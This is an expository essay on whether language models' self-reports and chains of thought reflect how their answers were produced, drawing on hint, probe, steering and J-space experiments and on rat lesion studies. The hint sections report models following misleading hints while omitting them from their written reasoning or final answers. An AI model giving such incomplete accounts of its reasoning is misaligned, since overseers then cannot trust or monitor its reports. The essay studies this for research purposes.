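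Song and colleagues seem right about temperature, since such a model has no better evidence than the bystander with a stopwatch had. But their definition oddly implies that a model that locates injections correctly might not count as introspecting, simply because someone has built a good probe. Rubin and colleagues' probe needs far less computation than a language model and locates injections more reliably. By the same definition, people would no longer count as introspecting if brain scanners became cheap and accurate enough. It seems better to compare the model with an observer who has only the text and the behaviour, as psychologists do with people.

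For someone deciding whether to believe a model, the first dispute matters less than it might seem. A rule that printed "I divided" after every division and "I remembered" after every lookup would be useful, even if it did not represent anything as a state of the model.

### A state is not a reason

Reporting an internal state is different from reporting whether an answer was reasoned. Suppose a model answers that 91 is not prime and correctly reports that it was representing 7 × 13 internally at the time. It might still have reached the answer before it computed the factors. Experiments on injected concepts and altered tokens test only whether models can report internal states.

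The experiment with "bread" comes somewhat closer, since the model had to report whether it had intended a word. But a word can be intended in this sense and still come automatically, as most words in conversation do.

The studies of hidden preferences are closer still, because the weights describe what influenced a choice. But a model that has learned Gregor Samsa's tastes from many examples may apply them as automatically as an experienced driver brakes for a red light. It can correctly report that noise counted for more than price without being able to tell whether it considered either one as a reason. Atkinson and colleagues also asked for the weights in a different conversation from the one in which the model made its choices, so an accurate report described how the model generally chooses rather than how it made a particular choice.

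The addition case is the only one described here in which researchers compared a model's account of how it reached an answer with the steps that produced it, and the account was mostly wrong. They could also ask the model how it added 6 + 9, which it can presumably answer from its memorised table. If it described a calculation for both sums, its descriptions would not depend on its method. If it said that it remembered 6 + 9 but calculated 36 + 59, that would be more encouraging, but it could simply be guessing that small sums are easier to remember. A better test would keep the sum the same and change the method, for instance by training one copy of the model until it has memorised 36 + 59, then checking its internal steps to confirm that it no longer estimates the total. Both copies would answer 95, so their reports should differ only if they reflect the method each copy used.

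## Do written steps and internal measurements reveal how an answer was produced?

When Claude added 36 and 59, it wrote out no steps until someone asked how it had got 95. Many newer models write intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before giving a final answer. Developers train these "reasoning models" to write long chains because this makes them much better at mathematics and science. Because the steps come before the answer, they may show whether it was reasoned, but a step can come before an answer without helping to produce it.

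### What a chain of thought can be

Suppose a model has to multiply 17 by 24. It does a roughly fixed amount of calculation for each token it writes, so without written steps it must find the product before it writes the first digit. If it first writes "17 × 20 = 340" and "17 × 4 = 68", it can read these numbers back and only has to add them, so the written steps are part of the computation.

The chain may instead be a partial record. Perhaps the model did add 340 and 68, but it also found "408" in a note at the top of the prompt and would have rechecked its work if its sum hadn't matched. Or it may have retrieved 408 from memory at the start and written out a multiplication only because worked solutions usually contain one. The chain would then be a justification for an answer already fixed. The same words could appear in all three cases, so researchers can't tell them apart by reading more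 carefully and have to change something and see what happens.

### Hints that go unmentioned

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed models worked multiple-choice questions in which the right answer was always (A). The models then tended to choose (A) for the next question, and their written steps didn't mention the pattern. When asked whether "Wayne Rooney shot from outside the eighteen" is plausible, a model normally said yes, explaining that shooting from outside the eighteen-yard box is part of football. When it had seen the examples and "implausible" was option (A), it wrote that the phrase probably came from golf or American football. The shoppers made a similar mistake when they explained their choice of stockings.

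Later experiments measured how often a model's written steps acknowledge a hint that changed its answer. The model answers a set of questions, then answers them again with a hint pointing to a wrong option. If it switches to that option 20 times and its steps mention the hint in five of those cases, its acknowledgment rate is 25%. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this kind of test on two reasoning models, using six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answer 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The written steps were longer on average when they left out the hint, so lack of room was not the reason. When further training rewarded the models for relying on hints, they mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

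Young repeated the test on twelve models with public weights, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. The share of hints that models acknowledged ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Acknowledgment was lowest for hints that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer (35.5%), followed by hints that appealed to someone's opinion (53.9%). A model's family and training predicted its acknowledgment rate better than its size did.

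Many reasoning models produce a long "thinking" text and a shorter answer for the user. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) took 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading hint and searched both texts for words connected with that hint.

| Where the hint-related words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Thinking text and answer | 32.4% |
| Thinking text only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
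| Neither | 11.8% |

Anyone who reads only the final answers will therefore miss most of these influences. In the 819 cases where OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B followed a hint, words connected with the hint appeared in 93% of its thinking texts but in none of its answers.

These percentages depend heavily on the scoring. The search terms included "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which can easily turn up in a discussion of a science question for other reasons. A model may also mention a professor's opinion without acknowledging that it relied on that opinion. In another study, Young found that the scoring method alone can shift the measured rate by up to 30 percentage points, so a ten-point difference between two experiments may come only from how they were scored.

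Leaving out the hint also doesn't show that the written steps had no effect on the answer. The pattern of (A)s may have led the model to write that the phrase came from golf, and that sentence may then have led it to answer "implausible". The steps would then have helped produce the answer, even though they omitted one of the influences on it. To find out whether the steps affected the answer, an experimenter has to alter them.

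### Deleting steps and changing them

In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues tested whether Claude models use their written steps by cutting the steps short, inserting mistakes or rewording them, and then having the model answer. In the multiplication example, they might change "17 × 4 = 68" to "17 × 4 = 78". If the model now answers 418, it is using the written step. If it still answers 408, it has either ignored the step or silently corrected it. They found that the effect of such changes varied a great deal from task to task, so the same model may depend on its written steps for one kind of question and not for another.

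Cutting a chain of written steps short is also informative, but a correct answer after the cut is ambiguous. If a model asked for 17 × 24 answers 408 after writing only "17 × 20 = 340", it may have had the product before writing anything, or it may have computed the rest without writing it down. According to Young, researchers who studied the influence of individual steps found that this influence fades after about 70–85% of the chain.

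In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of predicting a model's final answer from an unfinished chain of thought. They made the model answer immediately, trained a probe to predict the answer from its activations, and had a second language model look for an answer in the text written so far. They call text performative when the model writes as though the question were still open but its internal state already favours one option. This is the case if the probe can identify the answer long before the second language model can.

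The result depended on the questions. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the beginning, while the reader became accurate only later. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three started near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between the probe's and the reader's rates of improvement, where 0 means they improved at the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA. For GPT-OSS-120B, it was 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA, so this model's text lagged behind its internal state even on hard questions.

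Stopping the model as soon as the probe was confident cut the number of tokens by up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA, with similar accuracy. Most of the text on MMLU, the easier test, was evidently not needed for the answer. In large models, the probe could read the answers to MMLU questions early, but in the smallest model tested, its accuracy started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the chain. So a large model might write steps to justify an answer it has already reached, while a small model might use the same steps to calculate the answer.

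An early answer needn't be final, however. A person may suspect at once that 91 is prime, start dividing to make sure, and change her mind when she finds that 7 divides it. To show that an early internal state influences the outcome, researchers have to alter that state. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, tested a simple decision this way: whether to call on an outside tool such as a search engine. A probe could sometimes detect the decision before the model had written any reasoning. When the researchers pushed the activations towards the opposite decision, the model changed its choice in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test, so in some settings most decisions stayed the same. When the choice did change, the model often defended the new one in its chain of thought, much as people defended a choice of photograph they had never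 made.

Some decisions seem to form much later. *Why2Speak* (2026) used a probe to predict whether a model would act or abstain. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the probe scored between 0.64 and 0.68 for the first three quarters of the chain, no better than a prediction from the text alone. Its score jumped to 0.976 at the end. The late score is weak evidence by itself, because by then the activations may contain a copy of what the model has just written. The low early scores are more interesting, but a probe can miss information that the activations contain. Boppana and colleagues found that a simpler probe scored near chance on activations in which their own probe could find the answer.

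Two other tests come closer to checking whether a model gave an answer for the stated reasons. One makes the model unlearn the knowledge behind a particular step and checks whether its answer changes. The other, which *Position* (2026) describes, changes the details in the question that the chain of thought presents as decisive. If a model recommends a flat and gives its quietness as the reason, the experimenter describes the same flat as noisy. If the model still recommends it, now for its large kitchen, quietness probably wasn't the reason for the first recommendation. This test closely matches the working definition of a reasoned response as one that would change if the considerations behind it changed.

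No single test establishes how an answer was produced. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that even the studies that check such tests against a known right answer use tasks built for the purpose, so a test that works there may fail elsewhere. Results from older models also may not apply to newer ones. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) report OpenAI's own finding that GPT-6 Astra can do a greatly expanded range of tasks without any chain of thought. When such a model writes out steps, it is more likely to be capable of answering without them.

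### "Let me check"

Reasoning models often reach an answer, write something like "let me double-check", and go on for several more paragraphs. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,427 chains of reasoning from each of eight models on five sets of mathematics problems, comparing each possible answer in a chain with the next. Over 90% of the written checks left the answer unchanged, and usually under 2% corrected a wrong one. The text after the first answer made up 17% to 48% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

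Even careful checking mostly confirms a model's first answers when most of them are right. A fairer measure is the share of wrong answers that the model corrects. If its first answer is right 70% of the time and its final answer 73% of the time, checking has corrected a net three of every 30 wrong answers. Checking that corrects so few errors is weak, but it is still genuine.

Other results suggest that many checks have little to do with whether a check is needed. The models in Kang and colleagues' study checked more on easy problems than on hard ones. In *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025), models received questions that lacked necessary information, as if someone asked how far a train travels at 60 kilometres an hour without saying for how long. Most of the reasoning models wrote early on that the question might be unsolvable, yet they seldom declined to answer.

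Some written doubts are meaningful, though. Boppana and colleagues found that backtracking and written claims of sudden realisation occurred almost only in chains where the probe also detected a large shift in the answer the model favoured. It was less clear whether the two happened at the same moment.

Kang and colleagues also found that checks can be useful in training even if they correct few mistakes when the model is used. They trained two models on solutions containing either one candidate answer or six, with the same total number of tokens. The models trained on six did about four percentage points better on average, but nearly all of the gain came from better first answers. Perhaps training on problems solved several ways makes a model better at solving new ones. Such a model writes more checks and makes fewer mistakes, so an observer could easily conclude that the checks were catching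 the mistakes.

### A rhyme chosen in advance

Experiments on written steps leave most of the model's internal workings unexamined. Anthropic's 2025 work on Claude 3.5 Haiku examined the model's internal activity as it added 36 and 59, and also as it wrote rhyming verse. Given a first line about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it, the model wrote a second line that ended in "rabbit". The researchers found that it was already representing "rabbit" before it began the second line, though they had expected it to write word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end.

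They then altered that representation. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote a line that ended in "green", which made sense but did not rhyme. The model had therefore chosen an ending and picked words that would lead to it, which shows that a measurement can reveal a step the model never wrote down. Planning ahead is not the same as reasoning, though, since a practised poet may think of "rabbit" without knowing why.

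### Concepts a model can put into words

In July 2026, another group at Anthropic published a more general method. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, wanted to know which of a model's internal representations it could put into words if the occasion arose. They ask, in effect, how a tiny change in the activations at some layer would affect the words the model goes on to produce. The answer differs from text to text, so they average it over a thousand texts:

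J = average of (change in final-layer activations ÷ change in activations at this layer)

J is a large table of such ratios, one for each pair of numbers in the two sets of activations. The model turns its final-layer activations into a score for every word in its vocabulary. Multiplying an earlier layer's activations by J and scoring the result in the same way gives a list of the words those activations tend to make the model output, now or later. Gurnee and colleagues call this method the Jacobian lens, and they call the part of the activations it picks out the J-space. The J-space holds around 25 words at a time and accounts for no more than a tenth of the variation in the activations.

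When Claude Sonnet 4.5 is given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although that word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, "8". When the researchers replaced the "spider" component with the one for "ant", the answer became "6". Across 50 such questions, each with one unspoken step, a replacement produced the corresponding answer 70% of the time. Replacing the unspoken step had its effect at earlier layers than replacing the answer did. The model therefore seems to have used the unspoken step to find the answer, which makes it less likely that the replacement worked only because "ant" already contains a trace of "6".

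The method also detected a planned rhyme. Claude was going to finish a couplet with "the coming fight". When the researchers replaced the planned word "fight" with "light", Claude wrote "morning light", so the new rhyme also changed the word before it.

Gurnee and colleagues then looked for tasks that do not depend on the J-space. They gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while the model processed the question.

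| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether a passage with a French sentence inserted switches language | Yes | Yes |

The results were much the same for eight passages. The word "Spanish" appeared in the J-space about equally often in all the tasks, but it affected the answers only in the first two. Someone who only read the J-space would have concluded that the model was using the word every time.

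In another task, a model continued a text with lines of equal width, which requires tracking how many characters it has written. The lens showed no numbers while the model did this, and altering the numbers in the J-space did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared, and altering them changed the answer from 46 to 65. So the model can use the same information in two ways, only one of which goes through the J-space.

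The group also removed the ten strongest J-space components at each token, except those for words the model was about to write. Even at the strongest setting, this hardly affected performance on MMLU, judging whether a review was favourable, or finding an answer in a given passage, but it badly damaged performance on translation, summaries and questions with an unspoken step. Performance on school arithmetic problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. This supports the idea that a chain of thought can be part of the computation, because the written steps seem to replace some of the computation that would otherwise happen in the J-space. The MMLU result also fits Boppana and colleagues' finding, in different models, that the answers to such questions are mostly present in the model from the start.

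Automatic tasks seem to bypass these representations, at least in the Claude models tested. Anthropic says that Claude interacted normally in the removal experiment but lost its "higher-order cognitive functions", a phrase that somewhat overstates the loss of translation and summaries. The lens detects only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings from the first third of the layers are mostly noise, so a task that appears to bypass the J-space may be using something the lens cannot detect.

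Gurnee and colleagues call the tasks that survive "automatic" because many of them resemble things people do without deliberate attention. They also suggest that independence from the J-space could define automaticity in a language model. Either proposal is reasonable, but they can't both be used at once. If "automatic" means "independent of the J-space", the claim that automatic tasks bypass the J-space is true by definition and needs no experiment to support it.

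### What rats lose

Researchers have been damaging parts of rats' brains for much longer, to test whether the rats still press a lever less when they no longer want the food it delivers. In a 2003 experiment by Simon Killcross and Etienne Coutureau, each rat had a lot of practice at one task and only a little at another. Healthy rats kept pressing out of habit in the well-practised task but pressed less in the other. Rats with damage to the prelimbic cortex, a region at the front of the brain, kept pressing out of habit in both tasks, while rats with damage to the neighbouring infralimbic cortex pressed less in both.

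The effects of the two kinds of damage together are better evidence for two processes than either effect would be alone. Damage to the infralimbic cortex left the rats more responsive to the value of the food. If damage had only abolished the adjustment, the reason might just have been that adjusting is the more difficult task and the first to suffer in any injured brain.

Similar results exist for other animals and brain regions. In *Premotor cortex is critical for goal-directed actions*, healthy mice learned to press in two settings that delivered food on different schedules, and they adjusted to a devalued food in one setting but not the other. Mice with damage to the premotor cortex adjusted in neither, although they ate as much as the healthy mice when food was freely available. *Cortical areas needed for choosing actions based on desires* (Manohar and Akam, 2017) discusses six patients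 with damage low in the front of the brain who had trouble adjusting their behaviour when the goal changed.

Goals and habits do not divide neatly between two brain regions, however. According to *Where Actions Meet Outcomes*, damage to the prelimbic cortex interferes with these tests only if it occurs before training. Rats damaged afterwards still adjust, so the region seems necessary for learning what an action leads to, but not for using that knowledge later. In the J-space experiments, by contrast, the researchers removed components while the model was answering and did not change its training.

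The same lesion can also have different effects on tests that are supposed to measure the same thing. Coutureau, Esclassan and colleagues (2012), in *The Role of the Rat Medial Prefrontal Cortex in Adapting to Changes*, found that rats with medial prefrontal damage kept pressing when the food came whether they pressed or not. Yet rats with the same kind of damage still learned to hold back when pressing prevented the food. Panayi and Killcross (2018), in *Functional heterogeneity within the rodent lateral orbitofrontal cortex*, report that rats with damage to that region still adjusted their actions when a food lost its value, but no longer adjusted their responses to a signal that the food was coming.

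### Measurements need a criterion

Psychologists already had a definition of habit and a test for it, and they used these to identify which presses were habits, rather than looking at the rat's brain. They then used lesions to find which tissue the difference between habits and other presses depends on. If they had started with recordings from the prelimbic cortex, they could have described its activity in detail without learning that it had anything to do with goals.

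Researchers can measure language models in great detail, but they have no agreed test for whether a response is reasoned or automatic, and the J-space does not supply one. Naming the language of a Spanish passage depends on the J-space, but most people who know Spanish recognise it at a glance, without deliberating. Using the J-space is therefore not enough to make an answer reasoned. Placing a line break does not depend on the J-space, but it does depend on the number of characters, which is a good reason for breaking the line there. The lens alone can't justify saying that the model breaks the line automatically, the way a pupil narrows in bright light.

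In another of Gurnee and colleagues' experiments, a model chose between A and B, learned that the outcome had made it "happy" or "sad", and then had to choose again. The J-space contained words such as "repeat" after a happy outcome and "switch" after a sad one, and swapping them reversed the choice. But a simple learner that repeats whatever was rewarded also needs some internal state that stands for "repeat", and hardly anyone would say that it weighs reasons. Finding such a state in the model therefore may not reveal a reason for its choice.

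People could accept a complete record of a system's internal steps and still disagree about whether it reasoned. Suppose the record showed that a system, asked whether 91 is prime, answered "no" because it had found the factors 7 and 13. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) argues that imitating the steps people use to think through a problem is a kind of reasoning, since it can produce new information. By that standard, the system reasoned. Boghossian would also want to know whether it took the factors to support its answer, and Korsgaard whether it could step back and endorse the conclusion. If reasoning requires endorsement, further measurement might find a process that checks the answer, but we would then have to ask whether that check was reasoned or automatic.

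Measurements become much more useful once someone has chosen a criterion for a reasoned response. To apply the working definition, an experimenter could replace the internal "7 × 13" with a state that stands for "no factors found" and check whether the answer changes from "no" to "yes". She could then ask whether 91 is composite and check whether the same factors now lead to "yes". A system that passed both tests would have used the factors as grounds for its answers, as the definition requires, even if it had learned to divide so well that every step was automatic.
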